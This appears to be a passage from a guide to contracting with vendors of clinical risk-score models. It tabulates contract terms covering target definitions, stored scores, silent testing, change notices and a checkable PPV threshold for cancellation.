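The repealed list of 31 items makes a good first schedule to a hospital's contract with a vendor. Vendors of certified systems have already written cards for their existing models, so they have little reason to object to the cost of supplying them. The hospital should remove the option to mark items as unavailable, or at least require a reason for each item marked that way, and add the terms below.

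| The vendor agrees to | What the hospital can then do |
|---|---|
| State the exact target, its time horizon and how the vendor dated the outcome | See whether the score predicts what the hospital wants |
| Supply results for at least one alternative target, and for scores from before the first treatment order | Find a wrong target or leakage without retraining the model |
| Report performance for patients with few past visits | Decide who needs assessment by other means |
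| State what share of training patients received the relevant treatment, by level of risk | Judge whether a low risk depends on that treatment |
| Store every score with its time and inputs, and export them on request | Run its own tests and investigate incidents |
| Provide a silent mode, and the means to withhold a random share of alerts | Test before launch and measure benefit afterwards |
| Let the hospital publish its results and share them with other customers | Pool cases with similar hospitals |
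| Give notice of every change, and tell all customers about a fault found at any site | Test an update before it affects care |
| Accept cancellation without penalty if the silent run misses an agreed result | Walk away from a poor model |

The last term should set a numerical threshold that can be checked from a spreadsheet, such as "a PPV of at least 20% at 40 alerts per 1,000 stays, counting only alerts before the first culture, lactate or antibiotic order". A phrase like "satisfactory performance" would lead to disputes. The hospital should allow for chance when it sets the figure, because with 100 flagged patients, a model whose true PPV is 24% would fall below 20% about one time in seven.

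A small hospital has little power to insist on these terms, particularly when the vendor also supplies its records system and switching would cost far more than the score is worth. It can buy through a group, or ask for the terms the vendor has already accepted from a large health system. If it can get only two terms, stored scores and the right to share results are probably the most valuable, because they let an organization with more staff do the testing.
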